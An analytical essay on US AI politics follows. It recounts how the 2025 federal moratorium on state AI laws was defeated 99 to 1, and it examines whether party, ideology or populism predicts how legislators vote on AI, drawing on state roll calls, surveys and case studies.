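To get past the Byrd rule, Cruz tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion federal fund for internet connections, mainly in rural areas. The bill added $500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband, and a state that wanted a share had to stop enforcing AI laws for ten years. CFO Dive reports that on June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether a provision breaks the chamber's rules, decided that this version satisfied the Byrd rule.

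Senators then argued about how much money a state could lose. Cruz's side said only the new $500 million was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said a loophole put the whole $42 billion at risk and a revised text released on June 25 had not fixed it. The parliamentarian reviewed the provision again and allowed a narrower version two days later.

The plan's effect depended on how much money states would lose by keeping their AI laws. If a state risked only its share of $500 million, California could have turned the money down and kept enforcing its AI laws, of which The Markup counts 20. Companies would then still have faced a patchwork of state laws, including those of the state they worried about most. If the whole $42 billion was at risk, few states could have refused the condition, and it would have worked much like the House's ban. It would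 also have been hardest on poor rural states, many of which vote Republican. Steve Bannon complained to Nguyen that the plan forced such states to choose between protecting their citizens from AI and getting them online.

### The case for stopping the states

Cruz mainly argued that companies could not cope with fifty different state laws. Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with them all (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. The National Venture Capital Association wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, to support the full ten-year moratorium. Obernolte denied that the moratorium was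 a favor to the largest companies and said it would help small ones succeed.

Supporters also argued that state laws would slow American companies down in their competition with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the provision would let these companies build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians", according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Other backers included White House AI adviser David Sacks, investor Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Cruz also made an argument aimed at conservatives. In a statement before the vote, quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, he said that without the moratorium the left would use state AI laws to "push their woke social agenda".

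The patchwork argument was partly about laws that states had not yet passed. In 2025 only a few states put specific duties on AI companies, but many more were considering it, and a startup would have more trouble than Google complying with a dozen such laws. Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, replied that many other industries already deal with different rules in different places. The argument about China depends on how much state laws slow AI development, which the moratorium's supporters mostly took for granted. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, said that all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so".

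Thierer rightly told opponents who said the moratorium would leave AI companies with no rules at all that states could still use their general laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products against those companies. But the moratorium would have suspended the newer laws that states had written on matters such as deepfakes because the general laws did not clearly cover them.

Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, also supported the moratorium, although his spokesman said he would prefer that it last two to four years. Polis had signed a broad AI law a year earlier.

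### Why some Republicans opposed it

Many Republicans objected to the moratorium on federalism grounds. Greene called it "a pause for 10 years in federalism", MeriTalk reports. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian who usually distrusts both regulation and federal power, signed a letter asking Thune to drop the provision. His most likely motive was states' rights, since he had little interest in stricter AI rules, although Nguyen groups him with the long-standing critics of large technology companies.

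Republican governors raised a more practical version of the same objection. On June 27, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 others asked Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to remove the moratorium. They pointed to laws their own states had passed, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, and complained that Congress would suspend these laws when nobody had yet written the federal rules. They were careful to praise the rest of the package and described the moratorium as "one small portion" of it, which made it easier to oppose the provision without appearing to oppose Trump.

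Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee talked mainly about children and musicians. Her state's ELVIS Act prohibits using AI to imitate an artist's voice without permission, and Nashville's country music industry had campaigned for it. At a Senate hearing on deepfakes in May, she said there could be no moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive". So she wanted Congress to pass its own protections first, but did not object to preemption as such. One of those protections was the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill she had sponsored with a Democrat to make online platforms protect children from harmful material.

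Texas state senator Angela Paxton had similar concerns. In The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025), she called Cruz's provision "federal overreach" and said it would leave Texas unable to enforce its new protections against "deepfake AI child pornography". She was willing to accept a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce if states could handle the rest.

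Josh Hawley of Missouri was hostile to the technology companies themselves. In the last week of June, he promised on Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, to get the moratorium out of the bill. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist close to Trump, used the same show to attack what he called an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". According to the Associated Press, much of this anger went back to the pandemic and recent elections, when conservatives believed that social media companies had suppressed their speech. Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium, thought that hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor" in its defeat. He knew the conservative debate well, but he was on the losing side and may have found it more comfortable to blame his opponents' feelings than their arguments.

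These reasons are hard to separate because most opponents gave several. Greene talked about both federalism and Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, combined two reasons when he thanked Sen. Marsha Blackburn for defending state power as a counterweight to perhaps "the most powerful corporations in human history" (Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025).

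The opponents' motives are easier to distinguish by what each would have accepted instead. An exemption for child safety laws might have satisfied Blackburn or Paxton, but it would have done little to satisfy opponents who thought Congress should not suspend state laws, and nothing to satisfy those who wanted the companies to lose. Cruz tried such an exemption at the end of June.

### The letters from state officials

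State officials organized early and across party lines. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. On June 3, 260 state legislators sent Congress a letter against it. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists the signers as 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, from all 50 states. Two weeks later Blackburn and Cantwell held a joint briefing with their states' attorneys general, Skrmetti and the Democrat Nick Brown, so the two senators were already working together when they wrote the amendment that removed the moratorium.

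Some of the letters are stronger evidence than others. The 260 state legislators who signed one letter are less than 4% of the country's roughly 7,400, and their nearly even party split probably reflects how the organizers collected signatures. Their letter shows that Republican opponents existed in many states, but not how common they were. The letter from 40 attorneys general is more informative because they are a large majority of those in office. The governors' letter is also more informative, since 17 of the 27 Republican governors at the time signed it.

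All these officials had their own powers to protect, but that was not always enough to make an official sign. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, did not join the governors' letter, even though he had just signed a broad AI law that could have cost Texas its share of the money in Cruz's proposal.

### What the AI safety groups did

Several groups that want stronger safeguards for advanced AI worked against the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan organization in Washington, lobbied Congress and published the letter from the 260 state legislators on its website. ARI used arguments that almost any opponent of the moratorium could have made. It told The Texas Tribune that the provision could violate states' rights and weaken consumer protection, and that legislators would need to respond to new problems with jobs and online safety over the next ten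 years.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another bipartisan group, compared the moratorium to free trade agreements, which he said had also put innovation first and "had consequences for the American people". It was a shrewd comparison to make to Republicans, who had largely turned against free trade by 2025.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit led by former campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, prepared advertisements for conservative audiences on Newsmax, Fox News streaming and other websites, aimed especially at viewers in Washington. The ads were to feature conservative politicians who had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue", including Cruz himself. The ads were one of the few parts of the campaign against the moratorium that dealt with catastrophic risk.

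Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, worked mostly with children's organizations. When the House committee debated the moratorium in May, Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, read from Encode's letter of opposition and from letters by Consumer Reports and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. On June 27 Encode led another letter with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. The signers included the NAACP, the American Federation of Teachers, and socially conservative groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council. The letter was about sexualized chatbots, deepfake pornography and social media feeds that harm teenagers. It did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI, which had been central to the case for SB 1047.

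The groups probably chose these subjects because they were more persuasive, but a deeper reason was that the coalition did not need to agree on what the states should do. A safety advocate who wanted rules for frontier models and a parents' group that wanted rules for chatbots both needed Congress to leave states free to act. So did the dockworkers' union, which wanted state laws on automation, and Paxton, who wanted Texas to keep its regulation light. A coalition for a particular law would have had to settle these differences.

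But some of the relationships outlasted the campaign. In May 2026 Bannon and Steinhauser signed a letter asking Trump to have AI models vetted before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### The five-year compromise and its collapse

Republicans could lose only three of their 53 votes and still keep the moratorium if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it. A 50–50 tie would have kept it in the bill, because an amendment to remove it needed a majority. Blackburn's vote therefore mattered a lot to Cruz, and on Sunday, June 29, they announced a compromise.

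The new text shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and kept the link to broadband money. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) reports that the text exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the unauthorized use of a person's likeness, and was meant to protect the ELVIS Act. Blackburn said she was "pleased". The R Street Institute called the deal reasonable, and Cruz said Trump had told him it was "a terrific agreement".

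But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a condition that could have undone the exemptions. A company that sold voice-cloning software could have argued that the ELVIS Act burdened AI disproportionately, since the act's purpose was to restrict AI. The same argument applied to most state laws written to protect children from chatbots. More than 130 organizations, led by Common Sense Media, Encode, ARI and the Young People's Alliance, made this objection in a letter on Monday. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects similar statements from a dockworkers' union, a screenwriters' guild and road safety advocates. Judges would have had to decide what counted as "undue". Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that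 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected a flood of lawsuits and a different kind of patchwork.

Others would have rejected almost any compromise. Before the deal, a group of civil rights and consumer organizations had told the Senate in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that no version of the moratorium was acceptable. The liberal Consumer Federation of America thought the compromise was worse for the public than the original text. Davis thought so too, and called Bannon on Monday morning to ask for the first hour of *War Room* to campaign against it.

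Nguyen's account of the next 20 hours is based partly on interviews with Bannon and Davis. They told listeners to call their senators, and Davis later said 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and promised his audience would support her if she withdrew. Around 6 p.m. he announced on his show that she had. She confirmed this two hours later, saying the text could allow Big Tech to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 9 p.m. she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

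Nguyen counts the Senate as tied at 50–50 with Blackburn, Hawley and Paul on the Democrats' side. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then backed the amendment and gave it a majority. Her vote could have been decisive, since three other amendments failed on 50–50 ties during the same session. Supporters of the moratorium still hoped that Trump would endorse it publicly and win Republicans back. Davis had been urging the White House to keep Trump neutral, and Trump made no statement before the vote.

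Republican staff members and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were responsible for the reversal. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had also supported SB 1047, agreed that events went "basically" as the two men described. But Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. She had been criticizing the moratorium since May, and the objections from children's groups that Monday were close to the reasons she gave for withdrawing. Bannon may only have made it safer for her to return to her earlier position. His influence cannot be separated from that of the children's groups because both reached her on the same day, and Bannon and Davis had good reason to exaggerate their part.

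### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus, including its two independents, voted to remove the moratorium, and so did 52 of the 53 Republicans. The party difference was

|47/47 − 52/53| = |1 − 0.98| ≈ 0.02

The next recorded vote, thirteen minutes later, was on an amendment about wind and solar power, and it split entirely along party lines. The table compares the main votes on the moratorium and on the packages with and without it, counting only members who voted yes or no.

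| Vote in 2025 | Question | Result | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 13–14 | Remove the moratorium | 24–29, failed | 1.00 |
| House, May 22 | Pass the package with the moratorium | 215–214, passed | 0.99 |
| Senate, July 1 | Remove the moratorium | 99–1, passed | 0.02 |
| Senate, July 1 | Pass the package without the moratorium | 51–50, passed with the vice president's vote | 0.94 |
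| House, July 3 | Pass the package without the moratorium | 218–214, passed | 0.99 |

Between the House committee vote and the Senate vote seven weeks later, the two parties went from complete disagreement on removing the moratorium to almost complete agreement. Different people cast the two votes, and the governors' letter may have changed some minds in between, but most of the change probably came from the circumstances of the Senate vote.

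Cruz had already given up by then. He offered to let the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names, but she asked for a recorded one, according to Axios. He acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" and then voted for the amendment himself. He is very unlikely to have changed his mind, since in the same speech he blamed the defeat on "outside interests" and said that those who "hated the moratorium" included China, a teachers' union leader and Gavin Newsom, the governor who had vetoed SB 1047.

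Other Republicans who favored the moratorium were in the same position as Cruz. Once the provision was certain to lose, voting to keep it would have achieved nothing, and a future opponent could have run an advertisement accusing them of protecting technology companies from parents. Bereaved parents had been writing to senators that week, including Megan Garcia, who was suing the maker of a chatbot that she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Trump had not publicly endorsed the moratorium, so senators would not have been rewarded for loyalty either.

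Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, had announced two days earlier that he would not run again. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that he said this gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", though he was talking about his decision to retire, not about AI. His vote fits the idea that electoral pressure kept other supporters quiet, but one senator's vote isn't enough to establish it.

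The Senate's vote on the package is also a poor guide to opinion on the moratorium. The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) lists Collins, Paul and Tillis as the three Republicans who opposed the package. Collins and Paul had worked to remove the moratorium, while Tillis had just voted to keep it. Blackburn and Cruz both voted for the package.

Public statements made before the compromise collapsed are a better guide to how many Republican senators opposed the moratorium. The Texas Tribune named Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the most ardent opponents, and Gross reported that Jerry Moran of Kansas was also expected to vote against it. That is about five of the 53 Republican senators, or 9%. John Cornyn of Texas had "been concerned" about the effect on his state's new law but did not commit himself, and Collins declared her position only on the last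 night. Including both would bring the total to seven.

If the Senate had voted on the ten-year version in late June, and five of the 53 Republicans had joined all the Democrats in opposing it, the party difference would have been 1 − 5/53, or about 0.91. It would have been 0.92 with four Republicans opposed and 0.87 with seven. Public statements surely miss some private doubts, since Republicans had good reasons not to criticize a bill that Trump wanted passed by July 4. But even if 20 Republicans had privately been opposed, the difference would still have been 0.62.

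By the same count, Cruz seems to have been too confident when he said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Even with her support, he would have faced opposition from Hawley and Paul, and could have lost only one more Republican. Johnson, Moran and Collins might also have defected, although the exemptions might have satisfied some of them. The day before the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 to 1, the five-year version was probably within a vote or two of surviving.

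## The case that left and right still predict AI votes

The Republicans who fought the moratorium attracted attention partly because they were unusual. Few Republicans in Congress publicly opposed it before the Senate removed it, so anyone who guessed from party alone that Democrats would defend state regulation and Republicans would resist it would have been right about most members.

People who think left-right ideology predicts positions on AI can attribute the exceptions to the issue being new. Conservatives may worry about AI as much as liberals do, and they give up nothing by supporting a vague proposal, such as a bill to study AI, that doesn't settle how much power the government will have over companies. Once a bill lets an official inspect a company's software, it grants a kind of power that liberals and conservatives have disagreed about for generations. If this is right, the parties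 should vote alike on early, weak AI bills and increasingly disagree as the bills get stronger and politicians learn which side their allies are on.

A strong bill that wins support from both parties should count as evidence against the claim that ideology predicts AI votes. If bipartisan support is always explained as a sign that the bill was too weak to matter, no vote could ever count against the claim.

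### Votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022

Parinandi and colleagues made the most detailed study of early votes. They began with 181 AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures listed for 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. They then collected 32 roll calls from 2019 to 2022, mostly on final passage, with more than 1,700 individual votes.

Two people read each bill and decided whether it dealt with consumer protection, which they defined broadly as protecting the public from misuse of AI or promoting equal opportunity. A Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition counted, but a Utah bill to bring universities and companies together on AI projects did not.

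The researchers then estimated how the chance of a yes vote changed with a legislator's party, left-right score and committee, and with the state's economy. On consumer-protection bills, a Democrat had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%. The chance also fell by roughly 20 points from the most liberal end of the ideological range to the most conservative. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a consistent effect.

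The 16-point gap probably understates how far apart the parties were. The model included both party and ideology, so the gap compares a Democrat and a Republican with the same left-right score. In practice, Republicans are also more conservative than Democrats, which lowers their support further. But few Democrats and Republicans have the same score, so it is hard to separate the effect of party from that of ideology.

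Even so, 84% is a high level of support. The best guess about any legislator's vote on a consumer-protection bill was yes, whether the legislator was a Republican or a Democrat. Party only indicated who was more likely to dissent. The gap between the parties was also far smaller than the gap of 0.69 in the California Assembly's vote on SB 1047.

The 1,700 votes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many members voted on each bill. A single bitterly contested bill could account for many of the Republican no votes. Parinandi and colleagues reran the analysis to adjust for this, and Republicans and conservatives were still less likely to support consumer-protection bills.

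Parinandi and colleagues also found that AI votes became more partisan over time. The first AI votes divided the parties less than the average vote on other subjects, but by the last year AI votes were dividing them more. The argument from ideology predicts this, though they say they have no strong theory of what caused the change. Legislatures may simply have voted on more contentious bills in the last year.

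The formula for this trend, as printed in a footnote, is also odd:

| |D yes − D no| − |R yes − R no| | / 2

Here "D yes" is the share of Democrats voting yes, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The printed formula compares how united each party was, not how far apart the two parties were. If every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, it gives (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. Without the inner absolute-value signs, the formula gives 1 in this example and is identical to the party difference used for SB 1047 and the moratorium. The inner signs are probably a printing error, since the article describes the measure as showing how differently the parties voted. If the researchers did use the printed formula, the trend would not show that the parties were moving apart.

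### What state legislators said about regulation

Votes on bills don't show what legislators would have preferred to do. In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% said AI should be carefully managed.

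But Democrats and Republicans in the survey disagreed about what regulation should look like. Among Democrats, 67% wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred that the government monitor companies and offer incentives without formally regulating them. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building the government's own capacity and expertise in AI.

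| Position in the survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Supports a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of AI recommendations, such as on social media, outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Risks of self-driving cars outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% |
| Risks of AI in policing outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
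| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

The largest gaps in the table are on policing and weapons, which have little to do with regulating business. The parties argued about the police and the military long before AI, and legislators seem to have carried over their old positions. The parties were much closer on social media recommendations and self-driving cars, where they had no established positions.

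One part of the survey fits the argument badly, because the legislators' main disagreement about AI in 2021 divided both parties. Jacobson and colleagues used a statistical method to find the patterns that best summarized the answers to 12 of the questions. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and support for regulation, and had little to do with party. Party was important only in the second pattern, which accounted for 21%.

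The response rate was only about 2%, and legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. No one from California or Texas took part. About 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans responded. Even if the sample had been random, the 29-point gap on formal regulation would have a margin of error of about 17 points, though a gap that large is still unlikely to be due to chance. But a survey this small could easily miss a real gap of ten points, so it is better evidence that the parties disagreed about formal regulation than that they agreed about acting soon.

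### How bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado became partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also studied the hearings and votes behind five state laws and identified four "partisan triggers" that make an AI bill partisan. The first is the problem a sponsor says the bill will solve, since the parties already disagree about some problems, such as racial discrimination. The second is the policy tool, meaning what the law requires people to do. Making a company test an algorithm and report the results to the state, for example, is a stronger tool than making it tell job applicants about the algorithm. The other two are the groups that take part and the policy field in which legislators place the bill, such as criminal justice or education.

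In 2019 Idaho regulated software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill's sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, originally wanted to require proof that such tools were free of racial bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed, and a representative of the state's defense lawyers called it a theoretical problem compared with the unfairness of cash bail. Chaney then emphasized transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. After legislators removed the bias requirement, the Senate passed the bill 33 to 0 and the House 60 to 0, according to LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019).

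Groups with very different politics could support Idaho's House Bill 118. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) backed it, with requests for amendments, out of concern about racial bias. Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019), written for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group that scores bills, rated it favorably on open-government grounds. The bail insurers' trade association helped draft it because software that gets more defendants released without bail threatens the insurers' business.

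The final law still imposed a substantial duty on software companies, and a Republican legislature passed it unanimously. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) reports that developers had to make public all the data and documents they used to build or validate a tool and could not refuse by claiming trade secrets. The change in the stated problem seems to have mattered more than the strength of the law, though it must have helped that an established industry wanted it passed.

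Illinois passed two laws on AI in hiring. The 2019 law required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews, explain how it worked and get their written consent. Two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered support at a House hearing, and the Senate vote was 58 to 0, with all 19 Republicans in favor, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019).

In 2021 Illinois Democrats proposed that employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview should report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state, which would check for racial bias. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Connor's measure to eliminate racial bias in AI hiring processes*, the bill's Senate sponsor, John Connor, asked why people should accept racial bias from technology when they wouldn't accept it from human interviewers. Some Republicans thought the reporting would burden small businesses,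 but a Republican representative, Keith Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water".

The House passed the 2021 bill 112 to 5 and the Senate passed it 43 to 11, according to LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021). Jacobson and colleagues describe the opponents as a small block of Republicans, but that fits only the House. Republicans held 18 Senate seats, so if all 11 opponents were Republicans, most of the party's senators voted no. The two chambers voted on the same bill, so its problem definition and policy tool cannot explain why their votes differed so much. The problem definition and policy tool had also both changed since the 2019 law, so it is impossible to tell which change turned Republican senators against the bill.

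The clearest partisan fight was over a 2021 Colorado bill that prohibited insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminated by race, sex, disability and other traits. Insurers would have to disclose their data sources to the state insurance commissioner, test for discrimination and correct what they found (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). Jacobson and colleagues say these duties had no enforcement, which seems wrong, since the commissioner could investigate insurers and use their documents in legal action.

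Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the Colorado bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Michael Conway, the insurance commissioner, said his department lacked the resources to audit insurers' algorithms, so the companies should run "stress tests" and report the results (Claims Journal, 2021). A Senate committee approved the bill 4 to 3 along party lines. The full Senate passed it 21 to 14 and the House 41 to 23.

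A year later, Colorado restricted facial recognition with much more Republican support. The law paused new purchases of it by police and public schools and set up a group to propose longer-term rules. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor. The only two opponents to testify were a security industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 7 (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2022), and the House passed it 53 to 12 (LegiScan, *CO SB113*, 2022).

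The table compares votes in the three state senates. It also includes a Colorado law that gave consumers rights over the personal data companies hold about them. The Colorado Senate passed that law 35 to 0 in the same session as the insurance bill, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2021).

| State senate vote | Main effect of the bill | Result | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opens pretrial software to public inspection | 33–0 | 0 |
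| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent for AI video interviews | 58–0 | 0 |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race | 43–11 | at least 0.61 |
| Colorado, 2021 | Tests of insurers' algorithms for discrimination | 21–14 | about 0.93 |
| Colorado, 2021 | Consumer rights over personal data | 35–0 | 0 |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on government facial recognition | 28–7 | 0.47 |

The figure for Illinois in 2021 assumes that all the no votes were Republican, and the one for Colorado's insurance bill assumes that all 20 Democrats voted yes. For the facial recognition bill, the table counts Senator Kevin Priola as a Republican, because he joined the Democrats only after the vote.

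The two bills with the largest party differences were both about racial discrimination by private companies, which fits the idea of partisan triggers better than a simple rule about government power. Every Republican senator voted for Colorado's data privacy law, even though it put duties on far more companies than the insurance law did. The subject of discrimination and the united opposition of insurers better explain the fight over the insurance bill than the amount of regulation alone.

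Ideology alone also does not easily explain the facial recognition vote. The bill limited government agencies, which might appeal to conservatives who distrust government, but few Republicans in the survey thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed its benefits. Jacobson and colleagues think covering schools as well as the police helped the bill, because legislators did not treat it as just another criminal justice bill. The vote came after the insurance fight, so Colorado's legislature did not become steadily more partisan about AI.

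Republicans were in the minority in Illinois and Colorado but controlled the legislature in Idaho. Minority parties vote against bills more often, partly because they have less influence over what reaches the floor. This may have increased the party differences in Illinois and Colorado, but it can't explain why the same Colorado minority opposed the insurance bill but supported the privacy bill.

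Some of the early agreement may also have been shallow. Jacobson and colleagues call it a possible "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak law as a first step and Republicans accept it to approve a use of AI or prevent stricter rules. Both parties could then vote unanimously for notice and consent while wanting opposite things from the next bill. The second Illinois bill supports this idea somewhat, because most Republican senators seem to have opposed a stronger version of a law their party had unanimously supported two years earlier.

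### Which states and legislators propose AI bills

Democrats also tend to propose more AI laws. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 385 state bills for the Brookings Institution in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*. They looked for combinations of conditions that occurred with many or few bills. Two combinations occurred with many bills: a young population in a Democratic-leaning state, and high income in a state with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both.

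States with Republican-leaning electorates tended to have few bills, as did states with older populations and either low incomes or a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that states face two barriers. Some lack the money and staff to write technical laws, while others can write them but don't want to because of their politics.

These findings show who introduces AI bills, not how legislators vote on them. A bill that a Democrat introduces in a Republican state counts even if it has no chance of passing. The analysis also lists Virginia among both the states with Republican governors and those with Democratic ones, though Virginia had a Republican governor throughout 2025.

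Ideology is also hard to separate from resources. Langehennig's study of 43 states in 2023 and 2024, *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (2025), ranked legislatures by staff, pay and time in session. Democrats controlled six of the ten best-resourced legislatures, and Republicans controlled eight of the ten least resourced. A legislature like California's may therefore produce many AI bills because it produces many bills on every subject. Texas is an exception to the party pattern, since its Republican legislature ranked 24th in resources but seventh in the number of AI bills.

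But when Parinandi and colleagues used older data to compare whole states instead of individual votes, a legislature's average ideology did not predict whether it would adopt an AI law. Full Democratic control made adoption somewhat more likely, but the evidence for this was weak, and rising unemployment and inflation were better predictors of inaction. Party may have become more important after 2022, since the Brookings bills are more recent, but the two studies measure different things, so comparing them cannot establish a trend.

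Democrats sponsored about 70% of 204 AI bills introduced in Congress from 2021 to 2024, according to political scientist Heonuk Ha, interviewed in Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). Ha also found that the summaries of Democrats' bills described AI in more positive words than those of Republicans' bills. Democrats may therefore have sponsored more bills because they are more willing to use government, whether to restrain a technology or to promote it, and not just because they are more hostile to AI.

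### Do these findings apply to frontier AI?

The roll calls and case studies end in 2022, before politicians were arguing about frontier models. The early bills covered insurance, hiring and bail, where an algorithm might treat somebody unfairly, while SB 1047 was about disasters that had not happened. A legislator's views on discrimination may be a poor guide to their views on such disasters. In the Niskanen Center interview, Srinivas Parinandi called his study "already dated". He said that both parties were by then competing for AI investment and that Democrats had become more hesitant to regulate the industry.

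Still, the votes on SB 1047 were largely partisan, in the direction the older studies would predict. The bill would have counted as consumer protection under Parinandi and colleagues' definition, since it was meant to protect the public from dangerous uses of AI. But Republican opposition hardened as amendments weakened the bill, which counts against the idea that partisanship simply depends on how strong a bill is.

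Legislative leaders also rarely hold a final vote they expect to lose, which partly explains the high yes rates in the early roll calls. Bills that one party strongly opposed may have died in committee without a floor vote. Jacobson and colleagues studied only enacted laws, so they missed any such bills. This probably makes AI politics before 2022 look more harmonious than it was, which would help the case for ideology. But nobody can tell from final votes whether a bill died because of party opposition, a lack of time or indifference.

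The Republicans who defended state AI laws in 2025 are the hardest cases for the left-right explanation. One reply is that they were acting as conservatives, because conservatives also believe in states' rights and in protecting children from sexual material. That is plausible for someone like the Texas state senator Angela Paxton. But if conservatism can lead politicians to support or oppose the moratorium, knowing that they are conservative does not help predict their position.

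Left and right could still explain AI votes if researchers divided conservatism into parts and said beforehand which part would matter. Economic conservatives might oppose rules for developers, for instance, while social conservatives support rules for chatbots that children use. A single left-right score can't make that distinction or explain why most Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium when so few Republican senators had publicly opposed it.

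## The case that populism predicts AI positions better than left and right

Many people who fight the AI companies think the real divide is between those who distrust concentrated economic and technological power and those who trust the companies that hold it to deliver growth and national strength. They think this divide explains positions on AI better than left and right do. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* groups Steve Bannon with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It contrasts them with two senators it places in the middle, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Mark Warner.

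In September 2026 Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at a conference in Washington. Sanders said regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", according to Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026).

### Populists on the right

Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator who helped defeat the moratorium, made the right-wing case at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. In excerpts his office published (*ICYMI*, 2025), he said that America was founded on the worth and liberty of "the common man" and that AI, as companies were developing it, threatened that liberty. He said it would give more power to people "who are already the most powerful in the world" and put millions of others out of work.

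Hawley blamed much of this on transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He thought transhumanists looked down on ordinary working people and wanted to replace them. The American Conservative published a reply that called transhumanism "a fringe notion". That may be true, but truckers can lose their jobs to self-driving trucks whether or not the trucks' makers are transhumanists.

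Hawley also proposed reserving most jobs for humans, including all driving, and making companies report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. Under his proposals, the government would inspect frontier models, and people could sue companies that used their data. He called protecting children the "lodestar" and wanted strict technical standards for chatbots that talk to minors. Together, these measures would restrict AI companies far more than SB 1047 would have.

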